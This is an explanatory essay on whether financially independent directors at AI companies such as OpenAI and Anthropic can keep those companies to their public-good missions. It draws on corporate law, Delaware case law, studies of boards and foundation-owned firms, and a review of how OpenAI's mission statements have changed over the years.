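# Independent directors at AI companies: is financial independence from investors enough to serve a public-good mission?

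## What makes a director independent, and which AI companies rely on such directors?

An independent director is a board member who does not work for the company and has no tie to it that would compromise her judgment under the applicable rules. At most large American companies, a majority of directors are independent. Two leading AI developers, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), rely on them unusually heavily. Each company has a mission, a public purpose written into its founding documents. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Both companies have taken away ordinary investors' power to choose most or all of the directors, on the theory that people who do not stand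 to profit will hold the company to its mission when it conflicts with profit.

### What a board does

A company's board of directors selects and oversees its leadership, above all the chief executive, and the leadership hires and manages everyone else, as Anthropic explained in a 2023 description of its own governance. Directors meet a few times a year and do not run the business. *Independence Reconceived* (Hill and Nili, 2023) divides their work into advising managers, deciding major matters such as mergers and new issues of stock, and monitoring managers on behalf of shareholders.

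By default, shareholders elect the directors, can remove them, and are the only people who can sue them. Companies also often pay directors in shares. Anthropic concluded that all the key mechanisms of accountability in corporate law push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first.

The most powerful shareholders in a young technology company are usually venture capital firms, which buy stakes in start-ups hoping that a few will grow enormously. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), these firms typically invest in exchange for board seats and preferred shares, which carry privileges that ordinary shares lack. Together the investors often hold most of the votes, and through the board they can hire and fire senior managers or sell the company. In one of the paper's examples, the venture firm Sequoia ended up with 60% of the start-up NetScaler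 and the founder with 3%.

No matter who elects them, directors owe the company fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of someone who manages something on behalf of others. The duty of care mostly requires a director to gather the information reasonably available and think about it before she votes. Judges in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, find a breach only where directors were grossly negligent. The duty of loyalty forbids a director to put her own interests, or those of a friend or patron, ahead of the company's. It also requires good faith, including an honest attempt to watch for serious wrongdoing. Judges otherwise leave business decisions alone, so a board that informs itself and has no conflict of interest has usually broken neither duty, even if it makes a terrible decision.

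### How stock exchanges and judges test independence

Independent directors became common as a remedy for one particular problem, that managers may enrich themselves at shareholders' expense. Hill and Nili recount that in the 1950s chief executives picked their own boards, and 49% of directors were company insiders. Several companies then failed, including the Penn Central railway, whose board had approved a $100 million dividend without informing itself of the company's mounting debts. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds of the early 2000s, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. About 85% of directors at American public companies now count as independent.

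The stock exchanges set specific tests for independence, most of which cover the previous three years. A director fails if she has worked for the company in that time. Jobs held by her immediate family count too, though for relatives, the New York Stock Exchange counts only executive posts. She also fails if she or a close relative received more than $120,000 directly from the company in any twelve months of that period, excluding her fees for serving on the board. Under the New York exchange's rules, she fails if she works for a firm whose payments to or from the company in a single year exceeded $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater. The board must also find that she has no other relationship, whether commercial, charitable or familial, that would compromise her independence.

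The list does not include owning shares, and the New York exchange explains in its commentary on the rule that even a large holding does not by itself disqualify a director, because the concern is independence from management. That makes sense given the history. If the danger is that managers will waste the owners' money, a director who owns a lot of stock has a strong reason to stop them.

Stock exchanges treat independence as a status that a director has or lacks, but Delaware courts use no fixed criteria and assess it for each decision, considering whose interests are at stake. The same person can therefore be independent for one vote and not for the next. The question often arises in a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, typically against its own directors or officers. The claim belongs to the company, so its board would normally decide whether to pursue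 it. The shareholder can take over only by showing that the board is too compromised to decide fairly. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 1984 that an independent director decides a question on its corporate merits, free of "extraneous considerations or influences".

The best-known application is *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, from 2003. Shareholders of the software company Oracle accused four of its directors, including the chief executive, Larry Ellison, of selling stock while they knew poor results were coming. Oracle's board gave the matter to a committee of two new directors, who investigated at length and then asked the court to end the lawsuit. Both were tenured Stanford professors who had never worked for Oracle and didn't depend on the accused for a living. But one of the accused was also a Stanford professor and had once taught one of the committee members. Another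 was an alumnus who had made large gifts to the university, and Ellison had given it millions and was considering giving much more.

The judge, Leo Strine, refused to end the case because he saw how hard it would be for anyone in the professors' position to accuse a colleague and two benefactors of insider trading. He did not call the professors dishonest. "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus," he wrote in a passage that Hill and Nili quote at length, arguing that friendship, collegiality and the fear of losing standing in an institution also influence people. It mattered that the committee had to prove its independence. In most derivative suits, the shareholder has to prove the lack of it, and usually fails. Strine's ruling did not find that anybody had done wrong, and the four defendants won on the merits in 2004.

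Other Delaware decisions have been more forgiving. In a 1998 case about Disney, a judge held that the chief executive, Michael Eisner, could count as independent in a dispute over Michael Ovitz, a friend of 25 years whom he had recruited as president. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court accepted a committee whose members the defendants had invited onto the board. In March 2025 Delaware's legislature moved state law closer to the exchanges' approach. If a listed company's board has found a director independent under the exchange's rules, a judge reviewing a transaction with a conflict of interest must now presume that the director is disinterested unless a shareholder presents substantial and specific facts to the contrary. This makes an argument like the one that won in *Oracle* harder to make in such cases.

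### Independent of whom?

The stock exchanges and the Delaware courts test whether directors are independent of the people they supervise, mainly managers and sometimes a controlling shareholder. OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise financial independence instead. A director is financially independent, in the sense that matters for a public mission, if she has no stake in the company's profits and no pay or business that depends on its investors. She may still be close to the managers, the customers or the founders' social circle.

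Ruth Adler, an invented director of an AI company, owns no shares in it, has never worked for any of its investors and would gain nothing if its value doubled. She is financially independent. But she ran the company's research division until last year, under the chief executive, who gave her her first job. She now heads a hospital chain with revenue of $3 billion, which pays the company $20 million a year for its models, at a discounted price. The chief executive is her daughter's godfather, and most of their friends work at an institute that the two of them founded. If he proposed releasing a risky model that her hospitals were waiting for, the share price would not influence her vote, but her hospitals' interests and her ties to him and the company might.

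Under New York Stock Exchange rules, Adler would not count as independent today because she worked for the company too recently, though that will stop disqualifying her in two years. The hospital contract is below the exchange's limit of $60 million, which is 2% of $3 billion. Her fellow directors would judge her friendship with the chief executive under the exchange's catch-all rule. A Delaware judge could consider the friendship and the contract together, but only if somebody sued.

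Real appointments raise milder versions of the same questions. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, added Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He left long enough ago that a three-year window would not exclude him. He had also been one of the first trustees of the body that elects most of Anthropic's directors, which suggests how small this professional world is. In July the OpenAI Foundation had appointed the heads of two large financial companies, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said that their experience would be invaluable as OpenAI served more businesses. Running the kind of company that buys AI services is not in itself a conflict of interest, but an outsider cannot tell from the word "independent"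 which of a director's relationships anyone has examined.

### Benefit corporations, charities and boards that choose themselves

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the form allows a board to pursue all three at once. The directors largely judge how much weight each deserves. The form gives them more freedom but gives the public no power over them, because in an ordinary PBC the shareholders still elect the board and only they can sue it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that PBC status does not make directors directly accountable to anyone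 other than the shareholders.

A charitable nonprofit has no owners. It can earn money and own a business, but it cannot distribute profits to the people who control it. Like company directors, its directors owe duties of care and loyalty, but they owe them to the charity and its purpose, whereas company directors consider shareholders' returns. Because there are no shareholders to sue, the state attorney general, who supervises charities, is mainly responsible for enforcing these duties. OpenAI began as a charitable nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to fund its research. It reorganised in October 2025 after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

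An organization without shareholders needs another way to choose its directors. Many universities, museums and foundations have a self-perpetuating board, whose members pick their own successors. Investors cannot buy the seats and the public cannot vote the members out, even if the board is bad. The first members matter a great deal because their choices shape all the later ones. The OpenAI Foundation's board fills its own seats this way. The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors are chosen in roughly the same way. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search, and the sitting trustees now select new ones "in consultation with the company", as Anthropic put it when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined them.

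### Who appoints the boards today

OpenAI now consists of the Foundation, a charity, and OpenAI Group, a PBC that runs the business. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of the restructuring, says that only the Foundation can appoint the Group's directors, but others can also remove them. Most directors sit on both boards. Christiano and Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, sit only on the Foundation's board and attend the Group's board meetings as non-voting observers.

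*Our structure* lists every Foundation director except the chief executive, Sam Altman, as independent. It contains no rule on whether they may own shares, although under the earlier structure OpenAI said that its independent directors held none. After the reorganisation, the Foundation itself held a 26% stake in the Group, then worth about $130 billion, compared with roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for other investors and current and former employees combined. OpenAI says this stake helps align long-term incentives. It also means that directors with no money of their own at risk are responsible for a charity whose wealth rises and falls with the company's share price.

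Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) and its founders choose the company's directors. The trustees own no shares in the company and are paid only for their time and service. The trust elects a majority of the board through a special class of stock with no economic rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, provides for a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including elections to the remaining board seats. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds that share. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust and the founders can together elect every director. The offering closed on 20 November, according to Anthropic (2026). Buyers paid about $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion shares at $83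 each, but they cannot elect anyone the founders oppose.

The ban on owning shares applies to the trustees, who are not the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong from shortly before the offering, counts seven board seats. Two belonged to the co-founders Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. One belonged to a director elected by the investors, and the trust had the other four, one of them vacant. Because the founders hold most of the general votes, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which don't require such companies to have a majority of independent directors. Most of Anthropic's directors therefore need not meet the exchange's test, the most precise definition of independence available.

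At three large competitors, founders control most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet, which owns Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind, through the same kind of shares. Elon Musk's xAI has been part of his rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026. AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026), published in June just before SpaceX's expected stock-market listing, put his share of the votes at more than 82% and listed him as chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that it is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's law on directors does not govern its board. Most directors at Meta and Alphabet are independent, but they keep their seats only as long as the founders want them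 there.

| Company | Who chooses the board | Who may hold equity | Whose interests count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | The OpenAI Foundation, whose board picks its own members | The Foundation, Microsoft, employees, other investors | Shareholders, people the company affects, the mission |
| Anthropic | The LTBT for a majority; the founders' votes decide the rest | Founders, employees, business partners, the public; not the trustees | Shareholders, people the company affects, the mission |
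| Meta | Zuckerberg, through his majority of votes | Founder, employees, directors, the public | Shareholders |
| Alphabet (Google) | Page and Brin, through their joint majority | Founders, employees, directors, the public | Shareholders |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk, through his majority of votes | Founder, employees, directors, the public | Shareholders |

Fortune (2026), reporting on a paper by the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and the doctoral candidate Idan Reiter, counted only three for-profit companies that have ever installed what Fried and Reiter call mission guardians, self-appointed people with the power to override investors for the sake of a mission. The three are OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Stock exchanges and judges spent half a century working out how to find directors who would protect shareholders' money from managers, but the two AI companies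 need directors who will protect a public purpose, if necessary against the shareholders. The qualification the companies advertise most is that these directors do not stand to gain financially. If the people with the final say over an AI company make no money from it, is that enough to make them run it for the public good?

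## Why might a director with no stake in profits still fail the mission?

A director who owns no shares in a company has one less reason to put its investors ahead of the public, but that does not give her a reason to put the public first. Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, made this argument in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), a Harvard Business Review essay published shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. Tallarita thought that a company serious about a social purpose must restrain both its investors and its executives. But Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, reported in December 2023 that he did not think independence from these two groups was enough. The company would also need something to "encourage directors to pursue the social goal", such as incentives designed for that purpose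 or outside scrutiny of the board's decisions.

### What financial independence does not supply

Few people dispute that a director who gets richer when the company does has a motive to approve profitable but harmful products, and that taking away her stake removes that motive. In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg (2026) call for legal reforms to prioritize independence from investors over independence from founders or donors, citing the controversy at OpenAI as one reason.

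Nothing replaces the profit motive once it is gone. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call mission guardians "agents without principals". An agent acts on behalf of somebody else, the principal, who can normally reward or replace her. Humanity can't reward or replace OpenAI's directors the way shareholders can reward or replace an ordinary company's. Fried and Reiter add that a company can't fix this by paying guardians for results, because benefiting society, unlike making a profit, is too open-ended a goal to write into an incentive scheme.

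Financial independence also doesn't give a director the knowledge she needs. She may care a great deal about the public and still not know whether a new model would help somebody build a biological weapon. She also has no measure of success, whereas directors of an ordinary company can look at profits every quarter. If she delays a model that looks dangerous and no disaster follows, she may never find out whether she prevented one or only kept a useful product from people.

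So whatever leads a financially independent director to serve the public has to come from somewhere else. This does not mean such directors will fail, since plenty of people do difficult jobs well without a bonus. Most of the dispute is about how far a company can rely on conscience and reputation, and people who accept every step of the argument can still disagree about that.

The standard critique, as Fried and Reiter call it, is that guardians will do too little. The company needs investors to fund it, business partners to help it and founders to stay, and it relies on employees who hold shares. All of these groups can pressure a director even if she has no stake of her own. Fried and Reiter also worry that guardians may damage the mission by doing too much.

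### Why the same freedom works for shareholders

Ordinary directors also have wide freedom. Judges rarely second-guess them, and no contract specifies what they must do in most situations, yet shareholders usually do reasonably well. Matteo Gatti, who reviewed Tallarita's essay for Jotwell in 2024, attributed this to executive pay that rises with the value of the shares and to the markets for capital, labour and corporate control, which also push managers to serve shareholders.

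If a chief executive spent $500 million on a pointless new headquarters, her own shares would lose value. Investors would demand better terms the next time the company needed money, and other companies would be less keen to hire her. If the share price fell far enough, a bidder could buy the company cheaply, replace the board and sell the building. These consequences discourage such spending even if nobody foresaw it and prohibited it in a contract.

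Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model that will make the company money but help criminals defraud strangers of $500 million. Her shares rise, investors gladly provide more capital, recruiters are impressed, and no takeover bidder sees anything to fix. Lawsuits or angry customers might punish her, but only if somebody traces the harm back to the company. A board completely free to stop the release would be acting against all the pressures that make a board's freedom work in the first case.

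Companies have tried to tie executives' pay to social goals, but Gatti observes that managers still typically earn more by raising shareholder value than by achieving anything else. Unless somebody finds a better way to reward managers, he thinks the only workable option is more specific contracts. For example, companies could let the groups they affect appoint directors with a veto over sensitive decisions, or give those groups a right to sue. But corporate lawyers would have to draft these terms, and managers and investors pay the lawyers. Tallarita saw a related problem at OpenAI. The people who planned its structure had little incentive to limit profit without leaving loopholes, because investors would rather put their money into a competitor with vaguer promises.

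### A worked example

A simple inequality shows what changes when a director gives up her shares. The figures are invented, and real directors do not calculate like this. Assume that she opposes a harmful release if

m × L > c + s × B

L is the net loss the director believes the release would cause the public. m, her concern for the mission, is how much of her own money she would give up to spare the public a dollar of loss. c is what she would personally lose by opposing the release, such as friendships and her seat on the board. s is her stake in the company, and B is the profit from the release.

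Suppose m is 0.001, meaning she would give up $1 to spare the public $1,000. Opposing the release costs her $1 million, the profit is $10 billion, and an invested director owns 0.05% of the company (s = 0.0005).

| Director | Loss she perceives (L) | Weight of the harm (m × L) | Cost of opposing (c + s × B) | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invested | $2 billion | $2 million | $6 million | Approves |
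| Independent | $2 billion | $2 million | $1 million | Objects |
| Independent | $0.5 billion | $0.5 million | $1 million | Approves |

Financial independence makes a difference here, since the independent director objects to any loss above $1 billion, while the invested one objects only to losses above $6 billion. But independence only sets s to zero. If the independent director believes the company's assurances and puts the loss at $0.5 billion, she still votes with the investors, even though she gains nothing from it. She also approves the $2 billion harm if opposing it would cost her $3 million, or if she cares less than half as much about the mission.

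Ruth Adler, a hypothetical director, has no stake in the company's profits, but her hospitals buy its models at a discount and her daughter is the chief executive's godchild. Her interest in preserving these ties could easily be larger than an invested director's whole financial interest.

The example slightly understates the value of financial independence. People who stand to gain from a product find it easier to believe that it is safe, so giving up the shares may also raise a director's estimate of the harm. But competition can weaken a conscientious director's reason to object, because she cares about the harm her objection would actually prevent, and that may be very little if another company will release a similar model next month. Fried and Reiter make much the same point about the whole industry, warning that companies without guardians will take any profitable opportunities that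 guarded companies give up.

### Amoral drift and the employees who own shares

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) call a socially minded company's gradual move towards profit alone "amoral drift". In their explanation, this can happen even if nobody has bad values. In one of their examples, a company can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution damage. Society is better off with the clean option, and shareholders who care enough about pollution would vote for the clean option.

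Then a bidder who cares only about money offers to buy all the shares at a price that values the company at $120, and announces that if he gets a majority, he will force out the remaining shareholders at $110. A small shareholder knows that her own decision will almost certainly not affect the outcome. She does better by selling either way, because if she keeps her shares, they will be valued at the $110 price if the bid succeeds and at $100 if it fails. So she sells, as does everyone else, and the company becomes dirty even though most of its owners would have voted against that. Nobody has a financial reason to reverse it, because a buyer who paid $150 for the dirty company and cleaned it up would own a company worth $100.

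Hart and Zingales acknowledged that American law in most cases does not require directors to maximise share value. They thought some drift towards profit continued because many boards wrongly believe they have this duty.

In Hart and Zingales's model, people feel responsible for a company's harm in proportion to how much of the company they own, so a director who owns no shares would be indifferent between a clean company and a dirty one. Hart and Zingales were describing shareholders, and a real director who casts one of seven votes probably feels more responsible than one investor among thousands. Still, the model doesn't imply that a director with no stake would prefer the clean company unless we add an assumption about conscience.

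A hostile bidder cannot take over OpenAI or Anthropic by buying out ordinary investors, because those investors do not control either board. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025), the two companies protected themselves against the wrong people. The chapter attributes the main pressure towards profit to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own a share of the company's future profits and whom the company can't do without.

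Start-ups have little cash and pay in shares, which creates superstakeholders, the employees and suppliers who also have a financial stake in the company. In February 2024 OpenAI employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. A salaried employee usually prefers a cautious employer that will still exist in ten years, but an employee with a large block of shares may prefer a gamble. An outside shareholder who dislikes a decision can only complain or sell, while scarce researchers can leave together, as those at OpenAI threatened to do in November 2023. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and also supplied its computing power. Altman once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would have effectively paralysed the company's work.

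An independent director with no stake in profits may still hesitate to block a model if researchers might leave over the decision, because she could be blamed for wrecking the company. She may also sincerely conclude that blocking the model would prevent little harm if the researchers would build the same one for a less careful employer.

The chapter considers tying employees' pay to safety, for instance by giving them shares after three years, with more shares if the company has met its safety goals. But somebody has to decide whether the company met those goals, and a board that has itself drifted from the mission is a poor judge. Some of the worst harms might also appear long after employees receive the shares.

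The chapter calls its account of OpenAI speculative, and the evidence for it comes mostly from one week. Employees may have backed Altman because they trusted him or thought the board had behaved badly, as well as to protect their shares. Even so, the financial incentives are clear, and keeping shares away from a few directors does not remove them.

### What studies of ordinary boards have found

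Independent directors have a long record at ordinary companies, where the goal is easier to measure. *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black 1998, published 2002) was the first large, long-term study of whether board independence improves performance. For large American companies, they compared the proportion of independent directors minus the proportion of insiders with several measures of long-term performance. Companies with more independent boards did no better than others. Companies with low profits tended to make their boards more independent, but Bhagat and Black found no evidence that this helped.

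Later results are more mixed. Between 2003 and 2007, after the stock exchanges began requiring independent majorities, companies with more independent boards had better operating results, mainly because of companies that had added independent directors. But *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reviewed the research as a whole and concluded that nobody had established a relationship between independence and performance.

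A real effect of board independence may be hard to detect. Before the rules required independent directors, each company may have chosen the board that suited it, and afterwards most companies had similar boards, which left little to compare. A board can also become independent on paper without anybody joining or leaving. *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) points out that some companies met the new requirement only because the rules reclassified directors they already had, and it describes the clean evidence on mandatory independence as "limited and contested".

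These studies measure financial performance, so they can't show whether independent directors protect the public. But the rules on independence were meant to help shareholders, and markets and pay incentives already support shareholders' interests. Shareholders' gains are also easy to measure. If the benefit of independence is hard to find even for them, independence alone would probably not be enough for a public-good mission, which has none of those advantages.

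The collapse of Wells Fargo's reputation, which Hill and Nili describe, shows how a well-qualified independent director can fail without being corrupt. Stephen Sanger, the bank's lead independent director, had been a much-admired chief executive of the food company General Mills. In 2016 it emerged that Wells Fargo had opened more than 1.5 million bank accounts and 500,000 credit cards without its customers' consent. The board had received regular reports of complaints about sales practices since 2005. The Federal Reserve later told Sanger that he did not appear to have led the other independent directors in pressing managers for information and action, even after he knew how serious the problems were.

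Hill and Nili conclude that the usual definition of independence allows directors to be too passive. It guards against managers who are lazy or who help themselves to the company's money, but some of the worst decisions come from overzealous managers who sincerely believe they are doing the right thing. Leaders who think they are building AI for everyone's benefit are likely to make this kind of mistake.

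### Directors who owe their seats to one another

In *The Independence Illusion*, a May 2026 article for the University of Oxford's law blog, Stanford law student Jack Resnick argues that no director is fully independent. He says existing directors and managers choose newcomers they know and trust, so most people who reach a board have cultivated relationships with the people they will have to monitor. He argues that no disclosure rule can remove that bias, because "selection itself creates dependence".

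Resnick's best example is the payments company Block. Its board approved spending $300 million on Tidal, a struggling music-streaming service owned by the rapper Jay-Z, who was a friend of Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey. The judge who dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit called the purchase "by all accounts, a terrible business decision", but friendship alone did not make it illegal. In another case, Delaware's Supreme Court doubted a director's independence because she co-owned an aeroplane with an interested party. Resnick thinks judges rely largely on impression when deciding which relationships compromise a director's independence.

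The argument applies fairly strongly to the OpenAI Foundation, whose directors choose their own colleagues, and to Anthropic's trustees, who choose their successors. Even if a new member owes nothing to investors, she may feel deeply grateful to the people who chose her. In the worked example, this gratitude is part of c.

Resnick supports his case with court decisions and reasoning, but has no data on how directors chosen in this way behave. He also treats independence as nearly all or nothing, though a director who met the chief executive last month is surely freer to contradict him than one who has known him for 25 years. His tentative remedy, AI systems as directors, illustrates the wider problem. An AI director would have no friends on the board and no shares, but somebody would still have to tell it what the mission requires and how to recognise success.

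### The reply from charities

Charities are the best reason to doubt this argument. Many run hospitals, universities and food banks with unpaid boards and no shareholders to monitor them. Perhaps conscience, reputation and the ban on distributing profits are enough to keep an AI company's directors serving its mission too.

Economists have a respectable theory of why directors with no stake in profits might serve a mission well. Hansmann and Thomsen explain that nonprofits are useful where customers can't easily judge what they are getting, as with medical care. A business could exploit the customers' ignorance. People who can't keep the surplus have less reason to do so, which leaves integrity, pride in their work and the good opinion of others to guide them. Rewarding them for results can even make things worse. If a scheme can measure only some parts of a job, people neglect the rest,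 so a fixed wage may be better as long as they already care about the work. On this view, OpenAI shouldn't pay its directors by results, even if someone could devise a formula for doing so.

The best evidence comes from Denmark, where foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. The foundations' directors generally choose their own successors. They receive a fixed fee, which averaged about $13,000 a year in Hansmann and Thomsen's data, and outsiders can remove them only in extreme cases. On average, the companies are about as profitable as comparable Danish companies with ordinary owners, although standard theory predicts that they should be badly run.

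Hansmann and Thomsen studied 110 of these companies between 2003 and 2008. Companies that shared no more than two board members with their foundation earned 6.4% on their assets, compared with 3.8% for those that shared more. Some overlap seemed to help, since companies that shared one or two members did better than those that shared none. The researchers warned that part of the difference probably has other causes. But the result counts against the strongest version of Resnick's claim, because boards that choose their own members evidently vary in how independent they are, and that variation may matter.

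Hansmann and Thomsen suspect that the directors identify with the company's founder and feel responsible for what he built. They point to an exception among Danish banks. A 1988 law allowed savings associations to become stock-market companies controlled by foundations. Seventeen did so, and only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks that the foundations' directors had not monitored properly. These directors also had no incentive pay, but most of the banks had no famous founder whose work they might feel bound to protect.

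The reply answers the claim that people need a financial stake to do a job conscientiously, but it is less persuasive as a defence of AI companies' boards. Hart and Zingales observe that entrenching like-minded directors can work for a charity's founder, because a charity mostly decides who should receive money, so the directors' values matter more than their competence. At a business, the same protection makes it hard to remove incompetent managers. The OpenAI Foundation has to both give money away and oversee one of the world's most complicated businesses. The ban on distributing profits applies to the Foundation but not to the investors and employees who own most of OpenAI Group.

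Even supporters of foundation ownership do not rely on directors' conscience alone. Philea (2026) described a model law for European legislators that requires such foundations to have at least three board members, so that they can watch one another, and requires disclosure of dealings with related parties. Reputation can also fail as a check, because it can discipline directors only if other people learn what they decided and can recognise a bad decision.

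The Danish directors also had a mission that was easier to assess. Under the Hempel Foundation's charter, which Hansmann and Thomsen consider typical, directors must keep the founder's companies going on a sound business basis and give to good causes from the profits. A director who wants to honour the founder's wish can check the accounts to see whether this is happening. OpenAI's directors have to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and they cannot judge their success from any set of accounts.

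## Why can founders and directors read the same mission differently?

A founder and a director can both want AI to benefit all of humanity and still vote on opposite sides, because a one-line mission does not settle most of the decisions a board has to make. This difference between what founders and directors think the same mission requires is called an interpretive gap. Financial independence does not close it, because a director who owns no shares and owes nobody a favour can still be wrong about what the company exists to do. A founder can also be wrong about this, even after ten years at the company.

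### What "benefits all of humanity" leaves open

Anyone applying OpenAI's mission has to decide whether "humanity" means only the people alive today or also includes future generations. Suppose releasing a model a year early would speed up medical research enough to save a million lives, but add a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everybody. With 8 billion people alive, that chance amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, fewer than the million saved, so a founder who counts only the living should release the model. A director who also counts future generations should probably wait, because extinction would prevent far more than 8 billion future lives. Anthropic's purpose refers to humanity's long-term benefit, which favours the director's reading, but she would still have to judge how much to give up now for people in the future.

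The word "all" is vague too, because a technology that makes most people richer and leaves a few million out of work may benefit humanity in total without benefiting every human. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised to use any influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". Its chief executive has since put the danger of concentrated power first. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) contrasted a future where a few companies control superintelligence with one where ordinary people share that power, and wrote that OpenAI wants to get general AI to as many people as it can.

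Somebody who understands the mission this way sees harm in every delay, because delay keeps a powerful tool in a few hands. A director who worries mainly about engineered pandemics might want fewer people to have it. Altman accepts that very capable models could make it easier to create a new pathogen, but he argues that society needs defences that work against any pathogen, since no AI laboratory can ensure a good future alone.

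The mission also doesn't define how much risk is tolerable. Altman writes that OpenAI should err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax its constraints as evidence comes in, and few directors would object to that. But he also recalls that the company was once nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, the numbers that make up one of its early language models, and calls this "a misplaced worry". A founder might conclude that people usually overestimate the dangers of new models. A cautious director might reply that a harmless release doesn't prove the risk was small beforehand, and that today's models can do much more damage than GPT-2.

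More precise wording would help. Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, urged the company to define in its new corporate charter what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. The purpose clause that OpenAI adopted that October, which Fried and Reiter reproduce, mostly repeats the mission and adds that the company "may" support efforts to develop and distribute the technology safely. But founders have a reason to avoid detail, because it becomes outdated quickly. In 2016 OpenAI described openly sharing its plans and capabilities as part of its goal, and in 2018 it expected safety concerns to reduce how much it published.

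### Is building AGI first part of the mission?

OpenAI's Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would try to build such systems itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Critics of OpenAI's restructuring call this the stop-and-assist commitment. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI said it feared a late race that left no time for adequate safety precautions.

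Immediately afterwards, OpenAI wrote that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not be enough. A founder can use this sentence to justify building the next model, even when a director cites the preceding promise as a reason to help a safer rival. The promise also depends heavily on judgment, because somebody has to decide which rivals are value-aligned and estimate their chances of success. A founder who believes that no competitor is as careful as his own company will never see a reason to stop competing.

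Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, has said that the true mission is for AGI to go well, not for OpenAI to build it. Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted him in an open letter opposing the company's restructuring plans. However, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's annual tax returns and shows that for several years they described the mission as building the technology. The tax authorities can use this wording to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption.

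| Tax return | How OpenAI described its mission |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Advancing digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, free of any need for a financial return; helping the world build safe AI; sharing its plans openly |
| 2018 | OpenAI drops the passage about working within a larger community and sharing its plans |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | The mission is now to build general-purpose AI; OpenAI will develop and deploy safe AI itself |
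| 2022 | OpenAI adds the word "safely" |
| 2024 | One sentence remains, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity; safety and freedom from financial return are gone |

The removal of "safely" in 2024 is weak evidence that OpenAI changed its aims, because the remaining sentence had been in its Charter since 2018. The claim to be free of any need for a financial return had also fit the business poorly since OpenAI took on investors in 2019. But the tax returns do show that in 2022 a founder and a director could have quoted different official statements of the mission, one about building AGI and the other about ensuring that it benefits everyone.

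Altman's 2026 principles do not mention stopping to assist a rival, but he does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going any further. OpenAI also reaffirmed the Charter when it restructured. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission, and Delaware's attorney general obtained a similar commitment. Euronews (2026) therefore went too far when it compared Altman's principles with the Charter and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

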